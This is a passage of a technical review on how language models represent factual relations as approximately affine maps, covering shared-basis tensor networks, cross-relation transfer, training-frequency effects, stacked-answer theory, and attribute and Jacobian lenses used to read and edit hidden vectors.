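However, these ranks are the settings that worked best for edits, not the number of directions each relation needs. One direction is enough to separate two answers, and five are enough for six. Yet the search kept 74 directions for the gender associated with a characteristic, which has two possible answers, and 198 for "plays the instrument", which has six. A low rank also doesn't show whether different relations use the same directions, because two matrices of rank 100 could share all 100 directions or none.

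### Building many maps from shared parts

The shared set of matrices that Paccanaro and Hinton suggested in 2000 would make each relation's matrix a weighted sum of a few learned basis matrices:

R_k = Σ_j c_kj B_j.

In the circle of ten digits, for example, all nine relations can be written as weighted sums of the same two matrices, differing only in the weights. Let I be the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let J be a quarter turn, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). A turn of θ is then cos θ·I + sin θ·J. For "+3", which is a turn of 108 degrees, −0.309·I + 0.951·J has rows (−0.309, −0.951) and (0.951, −0.309), the same matrix as before.

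Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, built maps for GPT-J from shared parts in a similar way. They treated the 47 matrices as one order-3 tensor, a block of numbers with three indices: one for the subject's coordinates, one for the object's and one for the relation. A tensor network replaces this block with several smaller ones. In their simpler design, the matrix for relation k is

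W_k = P_o (Σ_j c_kj T_j) P_s.

P_s reduces the subject's 4,096 coordinates to a few, the small matrices T_j act as the basis, and P_o expands the result back to 4,096 coordinates. The weights c_kj come from a vector that represents the relation, after a third matrix, P_r, reduces that vector to a few coordinates. A constant coordinate appended to the subject's vector supplies the offset.

If the circle of digits lay in two of GPT-J's dimensions, P_s, P_o and P_r would have 8,192 entries each, and the two basis matrices would have four each. These 24,584 numbers would replace nine matrices with 151 million entries. One size that Christ and colleagues tried for the 47 relations has 100 coordinates each for subject and object, and eight basis matrices. It uses about 932,000 numbers, roughly 1/850 of the original 789 million.

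Networks with fewer than a million parameters did better than full matrices from the Jacobian estimator, which had a mean faithfulness of 0.41. Faithfulness here means agreement with the correct object rather than the model's own answer. The baseline was also probably weaker than it could have been. Christ and colleagues describe it without the scale factor β, and Hernandez and colleagues had a similar mean, 0.43, before they added it.

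Christ and colleagues trained each network from scratch to predict the correct objects. They did not compress the Jacobian maps, and they trained on many more facts than the eight used to compute each map. The result therefore shows that a small set of shared parts can replace 47 separate maps, but not how much the original maps have in common.

A fairer comparison is with separate low-rank maps, which Christ and colleagues trained in the same way as the networks. A limit of a million parameters in total restricts each of the 47 maps to rank 2, whereas the shared design above allows each relation up to 100 directions. The networks outperformed these maps too, so sharing directions uses parameters efficiently.

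The 47 relations may compress well because the useful information about all kinds of subjects lies in the same hundred or so directions, rather than because the relations have similar meanings. Their meanings overlap little, which favours the first explanation.

The networks also had some success with new facts. When Christ and colleagues held out a quarter of the facts, a network did at least as well as always giving the most common answer on 34 of the 47 relations. On a larger set of 79 relations, mean faithfulness on held-out facts was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always giving the most common answer.

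### Applying each map to other relations

To test for shared meaning more directly, Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They counted how often the top token was the right answer for the second relation. With 47 relations, this cross-evaluation gives 47 × 47 = 2,209 scores.

Most maps did best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on another one. The three maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a characteristic or a university degree were nearly interchangeable, and each scored around 0.65 on all three relations. The occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristic map did. The maps for the inside and outside colours of fruit did about as well on each other's relation as on their own, though they scored only about 0.3.

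Christ and colleagues chose many of the 79 relations because they seemed to share a property. The scores formed blocks, with high values among related relations and near zero between unrelated ones. One block contained relations whose answers are countries, and another contained antonyms of nouns, adjectives and other words. The block structure also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

Christ and colleagues concluded that the maps mainly extract coarse properties and do not encode specific relations. The Rényi Institute's *Our work on how LLMs store relations selected as NeurIPS Spotlight paper* gives the example of asking in which country people speak a language and in which country a landmark stands. On this reading, the maps for both questions extract "country of X".

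This would fit the theory of Ravfogel and colleagues, in which a subject's vector contains its answers as separate components that a linear map can extract. But in their theory, each relation has its own component, so the theory does not predict that different relations will share one.

### Relations left out of training

If the network has learned general properties, it might produce a good map for a relation it has never seen. Christ and colleagues tested this by training on about three quarters of the 79 relations and giving the network only the relation vectors of the other 20. Its maps beat guessing the most common answer on 15 of the 20 and beat the Jacobian maps on 12, but it succeeded only when a training relation was so similar to the new one that their maps were practically interchangeable. The network had learned to choose a suitable existing map and did not generalise more widely.

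The result was very different for arithmetic relations, such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 17". Christ and colleagues used 50 of these and again held out a quarter. Over three runs, mean faithfulness was 0.992 on the training relations and 0.96 on the held-out ones.

One likely reason is that these relations differ only in the amount added. If the vector (k, 1) represents the number k, as before, the matrix for "+X" is I + X·N, where N has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The two basis matrices I and N then cover every case, and the network only has to compute X from the relation's vector. Relations such as "capital city" and "plays the instrument" have no comparable connection.

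Two further tests show that the network depended on the language model's vectors. With random vectors for the relations, it could still memorise the training facts but did much worse on held-out ones. With random vectors for the subjects and objects, small networks could not learn even the training facts.

### Other reasons why a map might transfer

The form of the words can make a map work for a second relation even if the two relations have no property in common. Christ and colleagues found a large block of relations for which the map only has to copy part of the subject, such as the maker of a chip or the mathematician after whom a theorem is named. Similarly, the map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

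Another possible reason for the agreement is that the relations have the same answers. With only two answers, "man" and "woman", a score of 0.65 is not far above chance. Christ and colleagues compared their results on held-out facts and relations with those from always guessing the most common answer, but did not report this comparison for the cross-evaluation. A map that produced one answer more often than the other could therefore explain part of the agreement.

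Having the same answers cannot explain all of the pattern, because it is not enough for a map to transfer. Eight relations had the same two answers but split into two blocks, one of occupations, characteristics and degrees, and the other of names of people such as authors and athletes.

The split is also evidence against the maps encoding a very broad property, since a map that extracted gender from any subject would work in both blocks. The property that transfers is narrower, perhaps the gender stereotype of a role in one block and the sex suggested by a name in the other.

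Christ and colleagues expected some relations to share the property of age, but the maps fitted to these relations did not transfer between them at all. However, the relations have different kinds of answers, such as "lamb" for the young of a sheep and a year for a president's birth. A map that produces years will fail to produce "lamb" even if the model represents age the same way in both relations, so this test could not have detected a shared property.

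Overlapping facts are a third possible explanation. A country's capital is often its largest city, so one map can score well on both relations by returning the same city. Overlap cannot explain transfer between landmarks and languages, which are different subjects, but it could explain the results for fruit, because many fruits are the same colour inside and out.

A better test uses subjects for which two relations have different answers of the same kind. Rohweder and colleagues ran one on OLMo-3-7B, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The model correctly named both cities for all 22. They split each fitted map into its offset and its subject term, βWs, and combined the offset for one relation with the subject term for the other. They did the same for the sports and playing positions of 24 athletes. The table shows how many answers were correct for the relation that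 supplied the offset.

| Offset from | Subjects | Own subject term | Other relation's subject term | Subject term from a neutral prompt | Offset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

A map that combined the offset for capitals with the subject term for largest cities still returned 12 capitals. The offset alone returned none, so the offset supplied the kind of city and the subject term supplied the country. Rohweder and colleagues repeated the test with 500 offsets estimated from other subjects. On average, the swap changed the number of correct answers by at most one or two.

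The neutral prompt was "X is known for", which mentions neither relation. Its subject term worked almost as well as the original for athletes but much less well for countries. Although the matrices for capital and largest city can largely replace each other, they therefore seem to contain something about cities that the neutral prompt does not evoke.

In these examples, the view that the maps encode broader properties fits the matrix better than the whole map. Christ and colleagues always moved the matrix and offset together, so their cross-evaluation could not separate the roles of the two. The evidence from the swaps is limited to two pairs of relations in one model, and for countries even the unmodified maps were right only 12 times out of 22.

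The arithmetic relations also show that an affine map can encode a specific relation. "Plus 6" and "plus 7" apply to the same numbers and have answers of the same kind, so a coarse property of 13 is not enough to determine whether the answer is 19 or 20. The offset could distinguish the two relations here too. If a single coordinate holds the number, both maps multiply it by 1, then one adds 6 and the other adds 7.

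### What counts as one relation

In logic, a relation is a set of pairs, and two relations can be subsets of a larger one. A map that takes every landmark and every language to its country computes the larger relation "has this associated country", which includes both the landmark pairs and the language pairs. Its success on languages does not mean that it fails to represent where landmarks are. A separate map for each relation is unnecessary because the type of subject already determines which relation applies.

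Whether a map encodes a relation or a broader property matters when two relations give different answers for the same subject. For Australia, a map for capitals must return Canberra and a map for largest cities must return Sydney. If the whole affine map passes this test, it is reasonable to call it "the map for capitals". It is harder to justify giving the matrix alone that name, because the matrix for largest cities worked just as well with the offset for capitals.

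## Why training leaves some relations close to linear

Training rewards a language model for correct predictions regardless of how it computes them, so it doesn't require an affine map from subject to answer. Yet GPT-J's computation is close to affine for capital cities, though not for company CEOs. Some explanations are based on the transformer's architecture, others on its training text, and a recent theory on the problem of storing many facts in few dimensions.

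### The path through an attention head

At the last position of "Miles Davis plays the", an attention head gives each position i a weight a_i, and the weights add up to 1. It then computes

z = Σ_i a_i V x_i,

where x_i is the hidden vector at position i and V is a matrix that stays the same for every prompt. Separating the subject representation s from the rest gives

z = a_s V s + Σ_(other i) a_i V x_i.

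If the attention weights and the other positions' vectors stay the same when the subject changes, the first term is a fixed matrix times s and the second is a constant. The head then computes an affine map, with W = a_s V and the constant as the offset. Summing several heads in one layer keeps the result affine, and so does multiplying it by the decoder head.

In a real transformer, the attention weights depend on s. Suppose s is a single number that also serves as its own attention score, and the only other position has a score of 0 and contributes nothing to the output. The subject's weight is then e^s/(e^s + 1), which is 0.73 at s = 1 and 0.88 at s = 2. The output is this weight times s, so doubling s from 1 to 2 raises the output from 0.73 to 1.76, a factor of 2.4. The Jacobian estimator includes the effect of the changing weight, so its slope at s = 1 is 0.93, compared with 0.73 for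 a fixed weight.

Normalisation also bends the path, and so do the multilayer perceptrons, whose units respond strongly to some inputs and hardly at all to others.

For a single relation, the attention weights may still be almost constant, because the words that express the relation are the same in every prompt and the subjects are all of one kind. When a head already attends strongly to the subject, its attention weight also changes little with the score. In the example, raising the score from 5 to 6 raises the weight only from 0.993 to 0.998.

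This argument explains how a relation can be nearly linear in a network full of non-linear parts. It doesn't explain why the relation between countries and their capitals is nearly linear while the one between companies and their CEOs isn't, since both go through the same attention heads. Attention may not be necessary, because Sen Sharma and colleagues found a similar division between nearly linear relations and others in Mamba, which has no attention.

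### How heads extract an attribute

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information about the subject reaches the answer. They blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking the words of the relation lowered this probability most in earlier layers, and blocking the subject lowered it most in later ones.

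They inferred a three-step process from this and the contents of the hidden vectors. First, early multilayer perceptrons add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then moves to the last position. Finally, attention heads at the last position extract the requested attribute from the enriched subject vector. The matrices of these heads often map subjects to their attributes directly.

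On this account, the model does much of the non-linear computation before the point where the fitted affine map starts. The map's input vector already contains the attribute, so the map only has to reproduce the extraction, which would be linear if the attention weights were fixed. This would also explain why Hernandez and colleagues got poor maps from the raw token vectors of most subjects.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that GPT-based models rely mainly on early multilayer perceptrons to recall facts, while in Qwen-based models factual associations are concentrated more in the attention modules. But answers are about equally easy to read from the subject's vector in both kinds of model. For facts about people, the probes of Ravfogel and colleagues had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.71 in Qwen3-14B and 0.70 in Llama-3.1-8B. Which module supplies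 the attribute therefore seems to matter less than whether the attribute reaches the subject's vector.

A single attention head rarely determines the model's answer. Chughtai and colleagues (2024) found in *Summing Up the Facts* that several independent mechanisms add to the right answer's score, and that any one of them may be too weak to make it the highest. Some heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of its attributes, whatever the question. Others attend to the relation and raise the scores of all plausible answers, such as all countries.

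Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of". Suppose the subject heads give Rome 4 points, Italy 3 and Spain 0, while the relation heads give Italy and Spain 3 points each and Rome 0. Rome would score highest with the subject heads alone, and Italy and Spain would tie with the relation heads alone. Adding the two sets of scores puts Italy first with 6 points, ahead of Rome with 4 and Spain with 3.

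An affine map suits this kind of addition well. The relation heads contribute the same amount for every subject, which belongs in the offset, and the subject heads supply Ws. Rohweder and colleagues' swaps of offsets between capitals and largest cities are consistent with this account. The account fails if a later layer responds to a particular combination of subject and relation, because that layer's contribution is not a sum of separate subject and relation parts.

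### How often subject and object occur together

Merullo and colleagues searched the training text for what distinguishes relations that are close to linear from those that are not. They used factual relations from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset and three models with public training data: GPT-J and early versions of OLMo with one and seven billion parameters. For each fact, they counted how often the subject and the object occurred together in the training text. They did not require the text to state the relation, because they assumed that text containing both names usually does. They then compared each relation's average count with the causality score of its fitted map.

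In the OLMo models, the correlation between the two was 0.82. It was lower for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) and of the object alone (0.59), so the pairing matters more than how common each name is.

The mean causality score exceeded 0.9 above a threshold of 1,097 co-occurrences for GPT-J, 1,998 for the larger OLMo model and 4,447 for the smaller one. The smallest model had the highest threshold, but GPT-J had a lower threshold than the slightly larger OLMo model, which was trained on different text. Three models are too few to establish that size affects the threshold.

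The strongest evidence comes from OLMo's checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. The earliest checkpoint that Merullo and colleagues used had been trained on 41 billion tokens. For each checkpoint, they counted examples only in the text the model had been trained on by then. Relations above the threshold had high causality scores whether they reached it early or late in training, so the number of examples predicted linearity better than the stage of training did.

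The association can also be used in reverse. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to estimate how often a term occurred in the training text, using measures of how well the fitted maps worked. The regression's error was low even for a model trained on different text.

### Whether frequency is the cause

Predicting frequency from linearity doesn't show whether one causes the other or something else causes both. Countries and capitals often occur together, but they also have short, common names, and a model learns them easily. Merullo and colleagues found that linearity was also highly correlated with a model's accuracy on a relation. Comparing checkpoints rules out some alternative explanations, because the relation stays the same while its count grows, but accuracy grows too. Some relations below the threshold also had good linear maps, so a high count is not necessary.

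A direct test would add sentences about some facts to the training text, leave others rare, and compare the resulting maps. Ravfogel and colleagues covered part of this in an experiment that trained a small one-layer transformer on sentences about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. Each fact appeared in five wordings, and training went through the text 20 times, so each fact came up 100 times. The network learned 99.4 percent of a large sample of the sentences.

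They then fitted an affine probe for each relation and tested it on new subjects. The probe used the subject's input vectors and ranked the right token first 85 percent of the time for people but only 56 percent for films. The facts were equally frequent, so their frequency can't explain this gap. The frequency of the answers might explain it, because many people share a language but few films share a director. The results also came after far fewer exposures than Merullo and colleagues' thresholds, though reading an answer with a probe is an easier test than changing it with an edit.

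Still, there is a plausible way for repetition to produce linearity. Take a model with one attention head, fixed attention weights and no other layers. The score of token y is d_y·(Ws + b), where d_y is its row in the decoder head. The gradient of the log probability of the right answer o with respect to the subject's vector is

Wᵀ(d_o − m),

where m is the average of all the rows, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Each time the fact appears, training adds a small multiple of this vector to s. It contains the answer's own row, passed through a matrix that is the same for every subject, so the vectors of all trumpeters move in much the same direction.

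The gradient in linear relational embedding has the same form, with b − m in place of d_o − m. The additions shrink as the model becomes more confident, which would explain why more examples eventually stop helping. In this simple model, a fact that appears twice would add less to s than one that appears two thousand times. In GPT-J, similar updates would apply to the early layers that compute s, and W would also change during training, so the calculation is only a sketch.

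### Answers stacked in the subject's vector

If each relation adds its own trace to a subject's vector, the vector becomes a sum of traces, one for each answer. Ravfogel and colleagues built a theory around this structure. In their model, each of N subjects has one answer for each of R relations, and every relation randomly pairs the subjects one-to-one with the same set of N possible answers. A one-layer transformer receives a subject and a relation and must produce the answer.

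They proved that such a network can answer every question if the subject's vector contains the codes of all its answers, one after another. For example, let the code for trumpet be (1, −1) and the code for the United States be (1, 1). If the first block holds the answer for "plays the instrument" and the second holds the answer for "citizen of", the vector for Miles Davis is (1, −1, 1, 1).

The multilayer perceptron has to copy the right block and suppress the rest. For each coordinate v of a block, it computes

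[v − f]₊ − [−v − f]₊,

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The number f depends on the relation in the question. It is 0 for the block that the question asks for and at least 2 for every other block. When f = 0, the formula returns v itself. When f is 2 or more, both brackets are negative, because v is either 1 or −1, and the result is 0. The network therefore returns (1, −1) for the instrument.

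This selector is non-linear because its behaviour changes with the relation. But once the relation is fixed, it only copies one block of each subject vector, and a matrix of zeros and ones can do that exactly. So each relation has a perfect linear map even though the network has a non-linear layer.

Ravfogel and colleagues also proved a version without a multilayer perceptron, with one attention head for each relation. The attention score depends on the relation and on a coordinate that equals 1 for every subject. The attention weight is therefore the same for every subject, so the argument from fixed attention holds exactly.

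Each code has only 6 log₂ N coordinates, all 1 or −1, where N is the number of possible answers. With 4,096 possible answers, a code has 72 coordinates, so its dot product with itself is 72. The proof shows that the codes can be chosen so that the dot product of any two different codes is at most 54, which means the right answer always scores highest. For 16 relations, the subject's vector needs 16 × 72 + 1 = 1,153 coordinates, the last of which is used to identify the relation.

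#### What trained networks do

Such a solution provably exists, but training might not find it, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer networks on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall. This is far fewer than in the construction, so the blocks must overlap. A linear map fitted for each relation recovered the answers for held-out subjects almost perfectly. Each relation is one-to-one, so none of those answers appeared in the data used to fit its map.

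A large range alone does not prevent a relation from being linear, at least in a small network with single-token names. Every relation in these networks is linear, even though each has 4,096 possible answers, more than four times as many as "father" has in the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues.

In a comparison experiment, the subject vectors were frozen at their random starting values and only the rest of the network was trained. The network still memorised all the facts for 16 relations, but it needed 512 dimensions, and the linear readout from the subject vectors performed at chance. A network can therefore store a fact without encoding it linearly in the subject vector. It can instead store the pairing of subject and answer in its other weights, like a lookup table.

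Stacking the answers reduces the number of dimensions needed. When training could adjust the vectors, the smallest sufficient dimension grew in proportion to the logarithm of N. With random vectors, it grew roughly in proportion to N, or to the square root of N if the multilayer perceptron grew too. Total storage does not shrink in the same way, because the table of subject vectors now holds the facts.

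In another test, Ravfogel and colleagues replaced every fact with a new random one. They calculated subject vectors that would encode the new answers, inserted them and left the rest of the network unchanged. The network produced correct answers to many of the new questions without further training, which a lookup table for the old facts could not have done.

#### From random facts to real ones

The theory assumes one layer, no normalisation and a single token for each name. It also treats facts as unrelated, although a person's city of birth usually determines the country. A large model may add the answers to the vector in the middle layers, after it has combined the tokens of a name.

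In the small transformer trained on sentences about people and films, however, probes did worse after the layer than before it, with average accuracy falling from 71 to 52 percent. Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out that after the layer, the vector at the subject's position must predict the next word of the sentence, which is not the answer. This resembles the "mode switch" that Hernandez and colleagues proposed for late layers, although probes in large pretrained models showed at most a slight decline there.

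The theory also suggests that relations combining two others, such as "the mother of the wife of X", should be linear less often, unless the combination is common enough to have its own block. To answer questions about all such combinations in a single pass by stacking, a model would need a block for every pair of relations. With 16 relations and codes of 72 coordinates, that makes 256 × 72 = 18,432 coordinates, more than four times the size of GPT-J's vectors.

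### Which linear properties equivalent models share

Two models can make identical predictions with different hidden vectors. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) asked in *All or None* whether a relation that is linear in one such model must be linear in the other. Again let f(s) be the vector after a text s, and f(s, q) the vector after s and a question q, both taken here from the last layer.

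Suppose that a second model has the vectors f̃ = Mf, where M is an invertible matrix, and that its decoder rows compensate for M so that every score stays the same. If the question is linear in the first model, with f(s, q) = Af(s) + a, then

f̃(s, q) = MAM⁻¹ f̃(s) + Ma.

The question is also linear in the second model, with a different matrix and offset. Earlier work had shown that a matrix M of this kind always connects two models that make the same predictions, if they have the same number of dimensions and if, in each model, the hidden vectors span the whole space and so do the differences between the decoder rows.

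Marconato and colleagues dropped these requirements. Without them, the matrix in general connects only the parts of the vectors that affect the scores. If a relation's linearity lies entirely within those parts in one model, it carries over to every equivalent model.

To see why the condition is needed, suppose every decoder row has a zero in its third coordinate, and that this coordinate of f("Miles Davis") records his instrument. The coordinate then has no effect on which word the model predicts after "Miles Davis". Another model could have an arbitrary number there for each musician and still make the same predictions, including the right instrument after "plays the". The instrument would be a linear function of the subject's vector in the first model but not in the second.

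This exception limits how far the theorem applies to fitted affine maps. Those maps start from a middle layer, while the theorem concerns the last layer. The theorem also requires two models to assign exactly the same probability to every possible text, which separately trained models never do. Valer and colleagues found that questions about tense were closer to linear in Llama than in Gemma, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the two models make different predictions.

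Marconato and colleagues say their result explains why linear properties are widespread, but not how they arise. They also noted that it does not fully explain the parallel differences that published plots often show between word vectors, such as from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest". The theory guarantees that equivalent models share this pattern only within the part of the space that affects the scores, and large distortions elsewhere would hide it in such plots. Since the pattern is visible, something beyond the predictions must favour orderly vectors. They suggested the training algorithm, the architecture or the choice of dimension.

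### What the explanations predict for company CEOs

The fitted map fails for company CEOs even when the model answers correctly. If the account of attention heads is right, either the CEO's name reaches the output by a route that a head's matrix cannot reproduce, or the name is missing from the company's vector at the layer where the map begins. In the second case, later multilayer perceptrons might add the name by responding to the company and the relation together. Recording which layers first raise the score of the CEO's name at the end of the prompt could test this.

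The theory of stacked answers allows for the same possibility, because its networks with random subject vectors also learned facts that no linear map could recover from the subject. Too little room in the vector causes a different problem. When Ravfogel and colleagues gave a network only 48 dimensions for 16 relations, its accuracy dropped to 59 percent, and 84 percent of its errors were answers to another question about the same subject. By analogy, a crowded vector for a company might make a model give the founder's name when asked for the CEO. Crowding would explain facts the model gets wrong more readily than it would explain a linear map's failure on facts the model gets right. But if the fitted map often returned the founder's name instead of the CEO's, crowding would be a likely cause.

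If frequency matters, the linear map should fit companies that often appear with their CEO in the training text better than obscure ones, and the fit should improve as a model reads more about them. More text in general has not been enough, since the map from company to CEO did no better in the much newer OLMo-3-7B than in GPT-J. Additional text may also make the relation harder to fit, because it pairs many companies with several successive CEOs.

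The edits based on the map changed the answer for some companies. If those are the companies most often mentioned with their CEO, rarity explains the failures on the others better than anything about the relation itself. If success is unrelated to frequency, researchers should look instead at how the model retrieves the name. The published scores are averages over all the companies, so they can't distinguish these cases.

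## What the fitted maps are used for

Applying a fitted affine map to a hidden vector shows what the vector implies about one attribute of a subject. Inverting the map gives the change to the vector that would change that attribute.

### The attribute lens

Hernandez and colleagues used the forward direction in a tool they called the attribute lens. For a chosen relation, the lens applies the fitted map to a hidden vector h and then applies the decoder head D:

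D(βWh + b).

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vector h can come from any token and any layer, so the lens can show where in the network an attribute becomes readable.

An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out the map and computes D(h). It shows which token the model would predict next if it stopped at that layer, but a hidden vector contains much more information than the next word. Hernandez and colleagues illustrated this with the prompt "Bill Bradley was a". Bradley, a former US senator, had played basketball and studied at Princeton. When applied to the hidden vectors at his name, the maps for "plays sport" and "attended university" each gave attributes of Bradley a high probability. The logit lens, applied to the same vectors, gave only candidates for the next word.

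The attribute lens returns an answer for every vector, even the vector at the word "was", and the offset pulls that answer towards typical objects of the relation. If the lens returns a sport for a word, that is therefore not enough to show that the model associates the word with that sport. If the maps encode broader properties than their names suggest, a lens for the country of a landmark may also return a country for a cheese.

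### True answers behind false completions

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the lens could recover a fact when the prompt led GPT-J to state a falsehood. One kind of prompt stated twice that the capital city of England is Oslo, then began the sentence a third time. The other stated the falsehood once and added the instruction "Repeat exactly". They applied the lens to the vector at the last mention of the subject, here England. The table shows how often the true object ranked near the top, over 11,891 prompts of each kind.

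| Prompt | Ranking from | First | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falsehood repeated | GPT-J's output | 2% | 33% | 41% |
| falsehood repeated | attribute lens | 54% | 65% | 71% |
| instruction to repeat | GPT-J's output | 3% | 17% | 25% |
| instruction to repeat | attribute lens | 63% | 73% | 78% |

The 2 and 3 percent figures only confirm that the bait misled GPT-J, because Hernandez and colleagues chose facts that the model completes correctly without it. The lens's scores are more informative. By the third mention of England, attention could have brought in information about Oslo, but the lens still recovered the true object from the subject's vector in more than half of such cases. The map approximates how the later layers behave on ordinary prompts, so this result suggests that the stored fact was still available at the subject and that the model's output depended on something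 else in the prompt.

A model that continues "Repeat exactly" with "Oslo" is doing what the prompt asks. The test cannot distinguish a lie from copying, so it does not show that GPT-J believed one thing and chose to state another. It also covers only facts the model can recall, so it doesn't show how the lens behaves when the model has no answer stored.

GPT-J completes only about 5,500 facts in the dataset correctly, so if the prompts came from that dataset, many facts must appear more than once.

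Flagging a statement as false whenever it differs from the lens's output would produce many false alarms, because true statements often differ from it too. In GPT-J, the fitted maps failed to match the model's correct answers 41 percent of the time, averaged over the relations. The failure rate was under 20 percent for capital cities but 94 percent for company CEOs.

### Answers about subjects that do not exist

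A fitted map can return a country for an invented building as easily as for a real one. Lu and colleagues proposed that language models have a similar weakness. They invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and asked four instruction-tuned models about them. The models should have declined to answer, but when one was asked which country "Tedoso Hall" is in, it answered "United States".

Models invented answers more often for relations that an affine map fitted well. The correlation between the fit and the rate of invented answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across models. Wrong answers about real subjects were more often real things of the right kind when the map fitted well, such as Nike for the maker of a product. When asked who someone's father was, the models often made up a name.

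Lu and colleagues suggested that models may need stricter evidence checks before they answer questions about highly linear relations. The strictness would be set for each relation rather than for each answer. They fitted the maps to real facts and did not apply them to the invented subjects, so the results don't show that a linear mechanism produced the answers. Guessing a country is also easier than guessing a CEO, whatever the model's internal mechanism, and their controls for the spread of possible answers only partly address this.

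### A direction for "located in France"

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu used the backward direction to find concepts. In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, a concept is a relation together with one object, such as "located in France". Its direction is

v = average of W†(o − b), scaled to length 1,

where W† is the low-rank inverse already familiar from edits, and the average runs over training examples with that object. To classify a city, one takes the dot product of its subject vector with the direction for each country and picks the largest. The scale factor β is unnecessary because every direction has length 1.

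This method doesn't need the map to produce the next token, so o can be an average over all the tokens of the object's name, taken from a layer before the last. Using all the tokens lets the method distinguish names that begin with the same one.

Chanin and colleagues compared these directions with a linear support vector machine, which is a standard trained probe, and with the average of the subject vectors that share an object. They trained on half of the facts and tested on the other half. They left out one-to-one relations such as capital cities, because every test subject would have an object that never appeared in training.

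To edit an answer, they subtracted the old concept's direction from the subject's vector and added the new concept's direction at every layer. They counted an edit as successful if the new object became more probable than the old one.

| Model | Method | Classification accuracy | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | inverted map | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama2-7b | support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.69 |
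| Llama2-7b | averaging | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| GPT-J | inverted map | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| GPT-J | support vector machine | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GPT-J | averaging | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The evidence for better edits is stronger than the evidence for better classification. The table gives every relation equal weight, however few facts it has. When Chanin and colleagues counted every fact equally, both classifiers scored about 80 percent in GPT-J. Over five random splits, the inverted map was significantly better in one and the support vector machine in another. The inverted map's advantage for GPT-J in the table must therefore come mainly from relations with few test facts. For edits, the inverted map was significantly better in all five splits for both models. The edit scores aren't comparable with the causality score of Hernandez and colleagues, which requires the new object to be the model's top prediction.

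The choice of examples mattered in an unexpected way. When Chanin and colleagues estimated the map from a single example, accuracy in Llama2-7b was 0.69 if that example had a different object from the concept, but only 0.31 if it had the same one. They did not know why, but the algebra suggests a reason. For one example with subject s₁ and object o₁, the offset is b = o₁ − Ws₁, so

W†(o − b) = W†(o − o₁) + W†Ws₁.

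The first term is the change that would turn one object into the other. If o and o₁ are the same, this term is zero, and only the part of s₁ that the low-rank inverse keeps is left. For France, the direction would then describe one French city without contrasting it with cities elsewhere.

The method needs labelled examples of every object, so it can't find a direction for a country that is missing from the training data. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) extends the idea to models that process images and avoids this limitation by using the rows of the decoder head instead of averages over labelled examples. It also prompts the model with a yes-no question about the concept, so the concept's name can have more than one token.

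A model can also guess the correct answer without having stored the fact. GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood. Chanin and colleagues expected their method to do better if they could exclude such guesses, but they had no easy way to identify them.

### Edits that should carry over to other facts

The edits described so far change hidden vectors during one run without changing the weights. A lasting edit should keep related facts consistent. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) describes a test of this on family relations. After an edit that gives A a new husband B′, the model should name A as the wife of B′ and B′ as the father of A's children, while its answers about other families stay the same.

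An affine map is of little use for such reversals because the map for "father" can send several children to the same point. A bilinear score sᵀRo, the form used in RESCAL, handles both directions the same way. It equals oᵀRᵀs, so the transpose of the matrix for "husband" can be used for "wife". The paper links consistent editing to this bilinear form and uses affine maps and offsets only as probes for comparison.

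### Lenses that need no relation

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Unlike the attribute lens, it doesn't require the user to choose a relation first. It uses an average Jacobian, as a fitted affine map does, but the fitted map covers only one relation and the path from the subject to the answer. For the Jacobian lens, they computed one matrix per layer from 1,000 varied prompts, averaging the effect of a vector at each position on the final layer at that position and all later ones.

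The Jacobian lens therefore lists words that a vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, across many contexts. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first at several layers, although "orange" appeared in neither the sentence nor the output. A map fitted for sports would not have helped here, because it can only be used to detect a sport.

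The two lenses also suggest different directions for the same word. If d is the word's row in the decoder head, its score under the Jacobian lens (before normalisation) is d·(Jh) = (Jᵀd)·h, so the word's direction is Jᵀd. Chanin and colleagues used an inverse instead of the transpose. Suppose the matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the output direction is (1, 1). The transpose gives (2, 1), and a vector's dot product with this direction measures how strongly the vector favours the word. The inverse gives (0.5, 1), the change in the input that changes the output by exactly (1, 1). Because the first coordinate has the larger effect on the output, the transpose gives it more weight and the inverse gives it less.

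Gurnee and colleagues also used their directions to edit the model's hidden vectors. When they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, it answered "Soccer". Swapping the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in those vectors changed the answer to "Rugby".

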